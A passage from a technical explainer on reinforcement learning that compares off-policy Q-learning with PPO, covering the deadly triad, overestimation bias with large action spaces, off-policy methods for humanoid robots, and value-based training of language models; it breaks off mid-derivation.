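If the episode ends after the action, the target is the reward. In the Australian example, suppose the target network assigns a value of 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.2 to "Sydney" after "It is". A stored transition in which "is" follows "It" earns no reward, so with $\gamma = 1$ its target is 0.9. After the next refresh, the target for "It" is also about 0.9. Information about the final reward spreads backwards in this way, one token at a time.

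Off-policy Q-learning trains on far older samples than PPO does. In the Atari experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018), the buffer held up to a million transitions, and the agent trained on 32 of them after every fourth action. Each transition was used about eight times, and once the buffer was full, the average sample was about 125,000 gradient steps old. In OpenAI's Dota 2 tests, making the samples only 256 steps older slowed PPO significantly.

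### Why any policy's data will do

The optimal action values $Q^*$ satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\big|\, s, a\big].$$

The average is over what the environment does after action $a$ in state $s$. The maximum replaces the behaviour policy's next action, so that policy affects only which actions were tried. An old transition from a poor policy is therefore as valid as a new one, provided the environment has not changed.

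The data must still cover the actions that matter, since the value of an action that no policy has tried is a guess. If the data covers them and a table stores a separate value for every state and action, learning from another policy's data does not diverge.

Reusing data is useful when samples are hard to collect, as they are for a physical robot. The Atari-100K benchmark allows 100,000 actions per game, which is less than two hours of play. On its 26 games, a value-based method called BBF reached a median score of 92% of the human level by training on each transition many times.

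Replay can also make training steadier. Kumaran and Hassabis report that disabling it severely worsened DQN's performance. One reason is that consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a minibatch of recent frames contains little information. Another is that the agent's own choices determine its new data. If the agent starts moving left more often, its next samples come mostly from the left side of the screen, and the network's estimates for the right side may become less accurate. A textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), gives this dependence as a reason on-policy value learning can diverge too. A buffer mixes the latest samples with older ones, so old data can remove one source of instability while adding another.

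### Divergence in two states

Sutton and Barto's name for the second source, in their reinforcement learning textbook, is the deadly triad, the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation. With function approximation, the same weights determine the values of many states, so an update for one state also changes the values of others.

Divergence can occur even with a single weight $w$. Suppose there are two states, with estimated values $w$ and $2w$. The first state always leads to the second, which ends the episode, and every reward is zero. The correct values are therefore both zero, and $w = 0$ gives them exactly.

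Take a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, and update only the first state. Its target is $0.99 \times 2w = 1.98w$, which is $0.98w$ above its current value, so the update changes $w$ to

$$w + 0.1 \times 0.98w = 1.098w.$$

The update raises the first state's value toward its target, but it also raises the second state's value by twice as much. The target therefore moves further away, and the next update is larger.

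The second state's own update would correct this. Its target is 0 because the episode ends there, and its value is $2w$, so the error is $-2w$. The gradient of the value with respect to $w$ is 2, so the update changes $w$ by $0.1 \times 2 \times (-2w) = -0.4w$. Updating both states together multiplies $w$ by $1 + 0.098 - 0.4 = 0.698$.

| States updated | Factor per update | $w$ after 100 updates, starting from 1 |
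|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.098 | About 11,500 |
| Both equally often | 0.698 | Practically 0 |
| Both equally often, if the second state leads back to itself | 1.094 | About 8,000 |

An on-policy agent would visit each state once before the episode ends, so its data would produce the stable result in the second row. The divergence also requires the other two parts of the triad, function approximation and bootstrapping. If each state had its own table entry, the first value would rise to 0.99 times the second and stop. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of 0, and each update of the first state would shrink $w$ by 10%.

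The last row is the version that van Hasselt and colleagues use, which comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997). Here the second state leads back to itself, so its target is $1.98w$ instead of 0, and each of its updates shrinks $w$ by only 0.4%. Updating both states equally is still off-policy, because an agent following the dynamics would spend nearly all its time in the second state. Stability requires roughly 24 updates of the second state for each update of the first. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through the same loop with 99% of the data from the first state. In that case, any small deviation from the correct solution, $w = 0$, grows.

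### What on-policy data guarantee

The example generalises. Write $f(s)$ for the number that multiplies $w$ to give the value of a state, here 1 or 2, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. With zero rewards, an average update multiplies $w$ by $1 + \alpha C$, where

$$C = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s) f(s')] - \mathbb{E}[f(s)^2].$$

Learning is stable if $C$ is negative and the learning rate is small enough. With data from the first state only, $C = 0.99 \times 1 \times 2 - 1 = 0.98$.

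In a long on-policy run, the next states $s'$ have the same distribution as the states $s$. The average of $f(s)f(s')$ then cannot exceed the average of $f(s)^2$, so $C$ is at most $-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[f(s)^2]$, which is negative. In off-policy data the two distributions differ, and the average of $f(s)f(s')$ can become arbitrarily large.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain two famous results. TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, bootstrapped with a neural network but learned from its own games, and it succeeded. Baird's six-state example from 1995 also bootstraps, but it samples all states uniformly rather than as the policy would visit them, and its weights grow without bound. Bootstrapping with a neural network can diverge even with on-policy data, so the survey's claim that any two parts of the triad can be combined safely is too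 strong. Gallici and colleagues derive a general version of the condition above and find a second term that can cause this divergence. The term depends on how the network's output curves as its weights change, so it is zero for linear functions.

This analysis also explains why layer normalisation helps. It limits the size of the last hidden layer's output regardless of which states are in the data, so off-policy samples can no longer make the first term arbitrarily large. A small penalty on the weights removes what is left, and the curvature term shrinks as the layer gets wider. With both changes, learning on Baird's example converged, mostly because of the normalisation.

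PQN, a Q-learning method that uses fresh data, beat PPO on a set of ten Atari games in both final score and training time (1 hour against 2.5). Adding a replay buffer of a million transitions made PQN's training take about six times longer, probably because of the time spent reading from the buffer. The final performance was the same, so old data did no lasting harm to a normalised Q-network in this test.

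### How often deep Q-networks diverge on Atari

DQN combines all three parts of the triad and still learned to play dozens of games. To see how often divergence occurs in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They ran each of 336 combinations of settings three times on every game, for a total of more than 57,000 runs.

They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. They call any estimate beyond this limit soft divergence. Soft divergence was common, and many estimates rose above a million. But no run produced unbounded values, and the estimates usually fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves similarly if each value is $w(f(s)+u)$, where $u$ is a second learned weight. The values grow at first, then converge to zero. The extra flexibility of real networks may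 therefore explain why their estimates recover.

The choice of target had a large effect on how often soft divergence occurred. Plain Q-learning uses one network both to choose the best next action and to value it. This tends to overestimate values, since the highest of several noisy estimates is often one that is too high. Double Q-learning reduces the problem by choosing the action with the network in training and valuing it with the frozen one. The reverse arrangement chooses with the frozen network and values with the one in training. Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, 33% with the reverse arrangement and about 10% with double Q-learning, so separating the roles and taking the value from the frozen network both helped. Using the frozen network for both roles, as the original DQN does, was also among the most stable choices.

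However, a frozen network does not fix the underlying problem. In the two-state example with updates of the first state only, $w$ moves towards 1.98 times its frozen value and levels off there until the next copy. If the copies are 100 updates apart, $w$ still diverges, but it only roughly doubles in the time it would otherwise have grown 11,500-fold.

The other choices changed the share of runs with soft divergence as follows:

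| Choice | Method | Soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | Q-learning | 94% → 21% |
| Larger network | Q-learning | 53% → 67% |
| Strongest replay priority instead of none | Q-learning | 52% → 77% |
| Strongest replay priority instead of none | Double Q-learning | 2% → 23% |

Multi-step returns add up several actual rewards before using the network's estimate, so they rely less on bootstrapping. They also weaken the argument for using any policy's data, because the intermediate rewards depend on actions that an older policy chose, which biases the target. If an old version of the toy model usually wrote "Sydney", a multi-step target for "It" would be low again. On Atari, longer returns improved both stability and scores despite this bias.

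Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to diverge less, because a flexible network can keep the values of different states separate, as a table does. With plain Q-learning, larger networks instead diverged more often, though with double Q-learning the rate hardly depended on size. The larger networks still got the best scores. Runs with unrealistic values generally played worse, but some with values around 1,000 played reasonably well. If every value is too high by a similar amount, the best action still has the highest value. The top-scoring combination even used the plain Q-learning target, with 10-step returns, a large network and no prioritized replay.

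Replay priority draws transitions with large errors more often, which makes the data less like what the current policy would see. Its effect supports the theory that off-policy data cause instability. But every run trained on old transitions from a replay buffer, and priority only changed which ones, so the experiment does not measure how much fresh data would have helped. The runs were also short, at about 20 million frames each.

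### Recent work on stability and scale

Researchers have since learned more about why these fixes work. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved that Q-learning with a linear function converges if one modifies the target network's update rule and adds a penalty on large weights. The penalty shifts the solution, so the algorithm does not converge to exactly the one that ordinary Q-learning is meant to find. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) analyses both common update rules, periodic copying and gradual averaging, but also only for linear functions.

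The drawback of a frozen target is that the network learns from outdated estimates, even when the transitions are new. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) reduces this problem by favouring transitions on which the frozen and current networks agree. On ten Atari games, this raised the median peak score by 38% and added less than 4% to training time. Peak scores ignore any later decline, so they are better evidence of learning speed than of stability.

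*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that begins when an action earns a reward. Learning raises the action's estimated value, and because the next frame looks almost the same, it also raises the estimated value of repeating the action there. The maximum in the target then tends to select that action, which raises the target further. Replaying one such transition repeatedly would take its estimated value to $r/(1-\gamma)$. For a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 100, even if the agent can earn the reward only once.

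The method does not let the target select the same action again after a positive reward. It also caps the targets, averages several networks, and resets any layer where a few weights have grown far larger than the rest. These imbalances grew faster when the network trained on each sample more often, so heavy reuse can do harm even when the values stay finite. The ban on repeated actions is crude, since repeating an action is sometimes the best choice.

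On Atari-100K, the method reached a median score of 105% of the human level, compared with 92% for BBF, although BBF had the higher mean. On Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, it averaged 0.40 on unseen levels, compared with 0.33 for PPO. The PPO score came from the benchmark's original paper, so a newer PPO setup might have done better. The gains were largest in games with frequent rewards, while mazes and other games with rare rewards remained difficult.

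*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports that small runs can predict how much data and compute larger runs will need to reach a given performance. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) examines how to divide compute between a larger network and more updates per sample, and reports that larger networks made larger batches usable. Predictable scaling would remove one practical objection to Q-learning, since developers could tune it on small runs first. But the first paper covers only training that keeps collecting new data, and leaves learning from a fixed dataset to future work.

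### PPO's critic and the triad

PPO's critic is also a neural network, and it usually bootstraps, so it has two parts of the triad. It differs from a Q-network in several ways:

| | Deep Q-network | PPO's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | The return after each action if the best actions follow | The return from a state under the current policy |
| Age of the samples | Often over 100,000 updates | A few updates |
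| Bootstrapping | After 1 to 10 steps in the Atari study | Gradual, or none at $\lambda = 1$ |
| Immediate effect of an error | A different action | A distorted advantage |

PPO's critic learns from samples drawn from nearly the same policy whose values it predicts, so its data are almost on-policy. Its targets also don't take a maximum over actions, which would favour overestimates. With $\lambda = 1$, as in ByteDance's VC-PPO, the critic learns from actual returns rather than its own predictions, so the triad no longer applies. These differences don't guarantee stability for a neural network, but they remove the cause of divergence in the two-state example.

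Errors also have different consequences. Suppose the best action's value is 0.1 higher than the second-best's, and the two value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A greedy policy then picks the wrong action 24% of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that such mistakes also affect the data the agent collects next, even if the errors average to zero. Kakade and Langford had the same concern about greedy policy iteration.

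An error of 0.1 in PPO's critic changes an advantage by up to 0.1, which makes a gradient step somewhat too large or too small, or occasionally reverses it. Value errors affect PPO's policy less than a greedy one because the policy is a separate function that changes only a little at each step, and random errors partly cancel over many samples. Systematic errors still accumulate, which is how a biased critic made PPO collapse on long reasoning.

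### The PPO paper's verdict on Q-learning

In the 2017 PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues wrote that Q-learning with function approximation "fails on many simple problems" and is poorly understood. They qualified this in a footnote, writing that DQN works well on Atari and similar games with discrete actions, but that nobody had demonstrated good performance on continuous control, such as the simulated robot tasks in OpenAI Gym. People sometimes overlook this qualification and cite the quoted words as evidence that value-based methods are inherently unstable.

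A lack of demonstrated success is weaker evidence than a record of failure, and none of the paper's own experiments includes DQN. On the robot tasks, the team compared PPO with other policy-gradient methods and an evolutionary-style search. On Atari, they compared it with A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, and ACER, which adds a replay buffer to that approach. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 of 49 games, compared with 18 for ACER. But over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19, so using old data did not prevent good final results.

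DQN also struggles with robots for a simpler reason than instability, which is that it finds the best action by comparing one output per action. This is impossible when actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint. DDPG, published in 2015, had already addressed this by training a second network to choose the action. A language model's vocabulary is finite, so the footnote's limitation does not apply to it directly, although its tens of thousands of tokens far outnumber the 18 actions in an Atari game.

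The remark is fair for plain Q-learning. The two-state example is about as simple as a problem can be, and one-step Q-learning without a target network produced impossible values in 94% of the Atari runs. The remark was already too strong in 2017 for deep Q-learning with the usual safeguards, and the results of PQN and of Chen and colleagues have weakened it further. The other half of the remark, that Q-learning is poorly understood, has remained more accurate, since researchers were still proposing new explanations for its instability in 2026. But PPO had no convergence guarantee for neural networks either, as Gallici and colleagues note, so the lack of theory does not favour either method.

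## What a large action space does to each method

An action space can be large in three ways, and a common argument for using PPO with language models doesn't distinguish between them. An Atari agent chooses among at most 18 actions, while a language model may choose among 100,000 tokens. According to the argument, value-based methods can't handle so many actions because Q-learning has to find the best one at every step.

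| | Next token | Robot movement | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy chooses | One item from a long list | Many continuous numbers at once | A sequence of tokens |
| Size | 100,000 options | One number per joint | $10^{5000}$ options for 1,000 tokens |
| How to find the best action | Compare all the options | Train a second network to search | Compare a few sampled candidates |

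### Finding the maximum

Maximising over a vocabulary takes little compute. A language model already computes a score for every token in a single forward pass, and a Q-network with the same output layer computes an action value for every token in the same way. Finding the highest value in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes about 100,000 comparisons. A model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, so the comparisons add less than 0.001% to the work.

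Robots are harder. The seven walking robots that Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained in *Bridging the Gap* have between 12 and 37 joints, and each joint needs its own command. Even with only three settings per joint, there would be about 530,000 combinations for 12 joints and $4.5 \times 10^{17}$ for 37. DDPG avoids listing them by training a second network, the actor, to output an action with a high estimated value. The actor's weights $\phi$ follow the gradient

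$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\, \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\big].$$

The first factor gives the direction in which to adjust each joint's command to raise the estimated value, and the second translates that into changes to the weights. One gradient covers all the joints, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of combinations. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) notes that DDPG can therefore be seen as approximate Q-learning. The search can still settle on an action that is better than similar actions but not the best overall.

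For whole responses, an exact maximum is out of reach. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, call online Q-learning often impractical for language because the action space is unbounded and rewards are sparse. In their work, an action is a complete piece of text containing the agent's reasoning and its next move, so the objection is about sequences and does not apply to single tokens. Their solution is to build a tree of sampled actions and compute

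$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in C} Q(s',a'),$$

where $C$ contains only the actions that the agent actually tried next. They then train a network to predict these values. The maximum is now cheap, but it can't find a good action that nobody sampled.

### Why the maximum is too high

Q-learning's targets tend to be too high because the maximum favours overrated actions. With more actions, a large positive error is more likely.

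Thrun and Schwartz calculated the size of this bias in 1993, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) recount in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. If the errors are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the target for $m$ actions is too high by up to

$$\gamma\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

No error can exceed $\epsilon$, so the bias levels off quickly. Normally distributed errors have no such ceiling, and the bias keeps growing, though slowly. With $\gamma = 1$, independent errors and equally good actions, the average bias is:

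| Number of actions | Errors spread evenly within $\pm\epsilon$ | Normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33$\epsilon$ | 0.56$\sigma$ |
| 18 | 0.89$\epsilon$ | 1.8$\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 1.00$\epsilon$ | 3.2$\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 1.00$\epsilon$ | 4.4$\sigma$ |

A large vocabulary has 5,600 times as many actions as an Atari controller, but the bias is only 12% higher in one case and 2.4 times as large in the other.

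Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver also prove that some overestimation is unavoidable when the actions are equally good and the errors average zero without all being zero, even if the errors are not independent. The overestimation is at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, where $C$ is the mean squared error and $m$ is the number of actions. This bound shrinks as actions are added, but the overestimation is that small only in the unusual case where one estimate is far too low and all the others are slightly too high. In their simulations with independent normal errors, the overestimation grew with the number of actions.

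Most tokens are nonsense at any given point in real text, so 4.4$\sigma$ is a worst case. If three tokens are equally good and the network reliably rates the rest more than about 5$\sigma$ lower, the bias is about 0.85$\sigma$, the same as with three actions.

However, even a small bias can add up through bootstrapping over many steps. Suppose $\sigma$ is only 0.01, each state has three equally good tokens, and the errors in different states are independent. Each token then adds about 0.0085 to the target for the token before it. Over 100 tokens this comes to 0.85, nearly as much as the reward for a correct answer. With 100,000 equally good tokens per state, the total would be 4.4.

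Overestimation can do harm even when the action space is small. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found that DQN's value estimates on six Atari games ended up consistently above the returns its policies earned. In the games where the estimates rose most, scores fell as the overestimation set in.

### What double Q-learning changes

Double Q-learning uses one network to choose the action and another to value it. If the networks' errors are independent, the second network is no more likely to overrate the chosen action than any other. So when all the actions are equally good, the bias disappears, however many there are. On the Atari games, Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the true returns than DQN's, and its scores were steadier and often much higher.

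The networks are never fully independent in practice. Double DQN values the action with the frozen target network, which is an older copy of the network that chose it. Double Q-learning can also underestimate values. If the first network picks an inferior action, the second gives a fair estimate of that action's value, which is below the value of the best action.

*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) constructs a small problem in which ordinary Q-learning overrates one branch while double Q-learning underrates another. A branch with more actions or noisier rewards looks better than it is. The paper's method measures how widely the estimated returns vary and relies more on double Q-learning where they vary widely. For language, this suggests that a state with many reasonable continuations would look better than a state with one obvious continuation, even if both lead to equally good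 answers.

They also prove a lower bound on the bias in this problem. After $N$ samples of each of $k$ actions, whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, ordinary Q-learning overestimates by at least

$$\frac{\gamma\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi \log 2}}\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{N}}.$$

Raising $k$ from 18 to 100,000 doubles the bound, and taking four times as many samples of each action would bring it back down. But there are also 5,600 times as many actions to sample, so the total number of samples rises about 22,000-fold. Taking the maximum therefore adds limited error, and the larger problem is collecting data on so many actions.

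With continuous actions there is no explicit maximum, but training the actor to seek high values has a similar effect. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured clear overestimation by DDPG on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. Double DQN's remedy barely helped, because the actor changes slowly and the current and frozen networks remain too similar. They trained two Q-networks instead and used the lower estimate:

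$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(\bar{Q}_1(s',a'),\ \bar{Q}_2(s',a')\big).$$

This rule is called clipped double Q-learning and is unrelated to PPO's clipping. It tends to underestimate action values, which Fujimoto and colleagues consider much safer than overestimating them, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so does not spread the error. Their algorithm, TD3, combines this rule with less frequent actor updates and with targets averaged over similar actions.

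### Actions that nobody has tried

A long piece of text is nearly always unique, so a store of past responses usually contains data on only one of the 100,000 possible next tokens for each state. The Q-network has to extrapolate the values of the rest from other states, and taking the maximum then tends to select the token whose value the network overestimates most.

Suppose the stored responses continue "It is" only with "Canberra", worth 1, and "Sydney", worth 0. Every other token is also worth 0, but the network's estimates for them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 40 of the untried tokens will then look better than "Canberra", and the highest estimate will be about 1.3. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate for an untried token would be only about 0.44, well below the value of "Canberra". With a large vocabulary, the network's errors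 must therefore be small even on tokens for which it has no data.

An agent that keeps collecting samples can correct such mistakes. When it outputs the overrated token and receives no reward, it learns a lower value for that token. Because the weights are shared, the values of similar tokens may also fall. An agent that learns only from stored data never gets this correction.

Double Q-learning does not solve the problem either. Two networks trained on the same data may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and even if their errors are independent, choosing a nonsense token makes the target too low.

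Extrapolating from one action to another is easier for robots than for language models, because a small change in joint angle usually changes the effect only slightly. Similar tokens are less likely to have similar effects. For example, "7" and "8" are similar tokens, but replacing one with the other can make a correct sum wrong.

### What the policy gradient needs

A policy gradient needs an advantage estimate only for the token that the model sampled. The network's output layer gives each token a score, which the softmax function turns into a probability. If the model samples token $a$ with estimated advantage $\hat{A}$, the gradient for the score of any token $b$ is

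$$\hat{A}\,\big(\mathbf{1}[b=a] - \pi(b \mid s)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest.

For example, suppose "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6, "Sydney" has 0.399, and the remaining 99,998 tokens share 0.001. The model samples "Canberra", which has an advantage of 0.4. The gradient is +0.16 for the score of "Canberra", about −0.16 for "Sydney", and −0.0004 for all the other tokens together. The actual changes in the scores are more complicated because the tokens share weights, but an overestimated value for a nonsense token can't dominate the update, since PPO never estimates that value.

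PPO still has to sample a good token before it can learn from it. A model that started with equal probabilities for all tokens would write any particular three-token answer once in $10^{15}$ attempts. Pretraining makes the search feasible by concentrating probability on a few tokens. In one RLHF run, Qi and colleagues found that the 20 most likely tokens covered 99.4% of the probability at the start of training. PPO therefore seems to handle large vocabularies easily largely because it starts from a pretrained model.

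A value-based method can benefit in the same way by maximising over only the 20 most likely tokens. In the worst case above, this lowers the overestimation from 4.4 to 1.9 standard deviations and excludes most of the tokens whose values would be pure extrapolation. But the method then can't select a good token outside the list.

Large action spaces cause a different problem for PPO on robots. The policy usually draws each joint's command independently, so the probability ratio of an action is the product of the ratios for its joints. If each joint has a ratio of 1.02, the overall ratio is 1.27 with 12 joints and 2.08 with 37. Both exceed PPO's usual limit of 1.2, and to stay below it with 37 joints, each joint's ratio would have to be much closer to 1. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the high variance of such ratios makes it impractical to reuse old robot data with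 importance weights.

PPO also applies the same advantage estimate to every joint, so it needs many samples to learn which movement helped. The gradient of a Q-network gives a separate direction in which to adjust each joint. If the Q-network is accurate, a value-based method may therefore improve relative to PPO as the number of joints increases.

### PPO and replay on Atari

In the 2017 PPO paper's Atari tests, which averaged three runs per game, PPO won more games than the replay-based ACER by average reward over all of training, but ACER won more by reward in the last 100 episodes. The paper describes the first measure as favouring fast learning and the second as favouring final performance. ACER therefore learned more slowly in most games but finished ahead, whereas people usually expect old data to speed up learning and make the final result less reliable.

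ACER also learns a policy directly, so its results are evidence about the effect of using older data, not about Q-learning. Atari games have small action spaces, which limits what results on them can show about larger ones.

### Early tests on humanoids

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a relative of DDPG whose actor chooses actions at random. It adds a bonus for entropy, so the actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

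where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate, as TD3 does.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) compared SAC with PPO, DDPG, TD3 and another off-policy method on simulated robots, with five runs per method. The hardest task was controlling a humanoid with 21-dimensional actions. DDPG made no progress on this humanoid, a simpler humanoid or the four-legged Ant. SAC matched the other methods on the easier tasks and beat them by a large margin on the harder ones. It also needed far fewer environment steps than PPO, which the paper attributes to the large batches PPO needs to learn stably on complex tasks.

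SAC learned the 21-dimensional task and DDPG failed, although both learn action values from replayed data, so old data and the number of dimensions are not enough to explain DDPG's failure. A variant of SAC with a deterministic actor and no entropy bonus varied much more between runs, which suggests that SAC's stochastic policy made training steadier. Overestimation seems to have mattered less, since SAC learned the task even with a single Q-network, though a second one made learning much faster.

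### Parallel simulation

These results measure learning by the number of samples, which matters most when samples are hard to collect. Simulators can now run thousands of copies of a robot on one graphics processor (GPU), and PPO became the standard method for this kind of training because data is so plentiful that PPO can discard it after use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends on-policy methods when simulated data is easy to generate and off-policy methods when data is hard to collect from real robots.

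Wall-clock comparisons can mislead if only one method runs many environments in parallel. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that PPO often reached strong performance sooner than SAC and TD-MPC2, an off-policy method that also learns a model of the environment. But PPO ran 2,048 environments at once, while the other methods used their default settings. The paper attributes PPO's lead to this setup and notes that PPO was less sample-efficient.

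Several groups have since adapted off-policy methods to parallel simulation. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, ran TD3 with up to several thousand environments and batches of 32,768 transitions. Half of the team then worked on *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), which also tuned a fast version of SAC called FastSAC. FlashSAC, from Kim and colleagues, uses a larger network and limits the size of its weights, internal features and gradients. Sabatini and colleagues kept SAC closer to its original form. Their results against PPO were:

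| Method and task | Source | Environment steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastTD3, simulated humanoids | Seo and colleagues | – | Faster than PPO |
| FastSAC and FastTD3, walking with all joints | Seo and colleagues | – | 15 minutes, well ahead of PPO |
| FlashSAC, 10 tasks with humanoids or robot hands | Kim and colleagues | 50 million for a better result than PPO's at 200 million | About a third of PPO's compute |
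| FlashSAC, real humanoid on flat ground | Kim and colleagues | – | 20 minutes, against 3 hours |
| FlashSAC, real humanoid on stairs | Kim and colleagues | – | 4 hours, against nearly 20 |
| SAC, five quadrupeds | Sabatini and colleagues | Same return from the same number | Slower than PPO |
| SAC, two humanoids | Sabatini and colleagues | Higher return from the same number | Slower than PPO in general |

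The times for real robots measure training in simulation, before the team transferred the policy to the robot. On 15 simpler tasks using quadrupeds and robot arms with grippers, FlashSAC was only slightly better than PPO. Its advantage was largest where the action space was largest, but one would expect the opposite if off-policy value learning failed in high dimensions.

Kim and colleagues attribute this advantage to coverage. They trained FlashSAC on a robot hand for a million steps, then collected another million steps from the final policy. In plots of the object's position against the finger movements, the replay buffer covered a much broader region than the new samples. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PPO, which also trains on varied data over a whole run, collected by each of its successive policies. But PPO discards the data after each update, so it can't reuse them later.

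### Why the results on speed disagree

All four papers show that off-policy methods can match or beat PPO's performance on humanoids, but they disagree about speed. Sabatini and colleagues argue that SAC's longer training time would be hard to eliminate, because SAC needs larger networks, more gradient steps and a lower learning rate. In each round, all their methods collected about 197,000 transitions, but PPO then took 20 gradient steps while SAC took 200.

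FlashSAC reduces this overhead by reusing data less. Its settings imply that it uses each transition about 4 times on average, compared with about 8 for Sabatini and colleagues' SAC. The teams also used different simulators, tasks and hardware, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the algorithms. Reusing samples saves more time when the simulator is slower.

Movement quality also complicates the comparison. With rewards that developers had tuned for PPO, FastTD3 learned to walk with arm movements too abrupt for use on a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed this, but PPO learned slowly with them and walked too slowly. Sabatini and colleagues likewise saw unnatural movement on one humanoid despite high rewards, and their SAC results varied more between runs than their PPO results did.

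### What made off-policy training unstable

Sabatini and colleagues traced SAC's poor record in parallel simulation to three problems, none of which was the number of joints:

- **Action limits.** Simulators often allow commands far beyond any useful movement. SAC spreads its early actions across the whole allowed range, so the robot thrashes about. They set limits from each joint's range of motion and started with small random movements.
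- **Time limits.** A simulation stops after a fixed time even if the robot is walking well. Treating this as a fall makes the robot's state look worthless, so the corrected method bootstraps from the last state before the reset.
- **Slow credit.** One-step targets pass rewards back too slowly on rough ground. They used five-step returns instead.

FastSAC was unstable in the *FastTD3* paper, and Seo and colleagues suspected that maximising entropy was difficult in high-dimensional action spaces. Later the same year they stabilised it on full-body humanoids with layer normalisation, gentler exploration and other tuning. The best correction for overestimation depends on the rest of the method. They found that averaging the two Q-networks worked better than taking the lower estimate in the stabilised FastSAC, although the lower estimate had generally worked better for FastTD3 without layer normalisation.

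Off-policy methods can also fail in small action spaces. In Kim and colleagues' tests on tasks they classify as low-dimensional, such as walking with a quadruped and pulling a cube with a robot arm, FastTD3 often failed or did poorly, while FlashSAC learned every task.

Parallel simulation may help by keeping the replayed data more recent. Seo and colleagues suggest that varied samples and large batches make FastTD3's updates effectively less off-policy, which weakens the deadly triad. The settings of later methods are consistent with this. Once FlashSAC's buffer of 10 million transitions is full, its average sample is about 10,000 gradient steps old. The average is about 2,500 for Sabatini and colleagues' SAC, and it was 125,000 in the Atari study of the triad. But more recent data is not always better, since FlashSAC improved as its buffer grew to 10 million transitions and learned more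 slowly only with much larger buffers.

### Where high dimensions are a real obstacle

Off-policy value learning can work in high-dimensional action spaces. SAC and its successors can control humanoids with dozens of joints, often with fewer samples than PPO and sometimes in less time. DDPG failed on the 21-dimensional humanoid, but it lacked the safeguards that later methods added, so its failure does not generalize to all off-policy value methods.

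The claim is much stronger when the agent can't test its value estimates. The robot methods above all kept collecting new data, so trying an overrated action could reveal that it was bad. With a fixed set of responses, Q-learning over a vocabulary has to rely on extrapolated values unless it restricts the maximum to tokens that the data support. When each action is a whole response, Q-learning can't list all the actions, so it depends entirely on which candidates were sampled.

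Success with 37 joints is also weak evidence that these methods would work with 100,000 tokens. In a robot's continuous action space, the Q-network's gradient points towards better movements, and tokens have no such gradient. But a language model can score every token at each step and starts with a good estimate of which ones are plausible, while these robot policies learned from scratch. Only experiments on language models can show whether those advantages make up for the missing gradient.

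## Value-based training of language models

Pretraining gives a language model a policy but no action values. A policy-gradient method can start from that policy directly, whereas a Q-network with a randomly initialized output layer would discard it. Brown and colleagues consider this a key barrier to Q-learning on text, because reinforcement learning would be infeasible without a pretrained starting point. RLHF's reference-model penalty offers a way around this barrier because, with the penalty, an exact formula relates the optimal policy to its action values.

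### Action values from log-probabilities

Let $\tau$ be the strength of the penalty, which InstructGPT set to 0.02. The action value $Q(s,a)$ now includes the penalties on all later tokens but not the one on $a$ itself. If we know these values, the best policy in each state maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[Q(s,a) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\Big].$$

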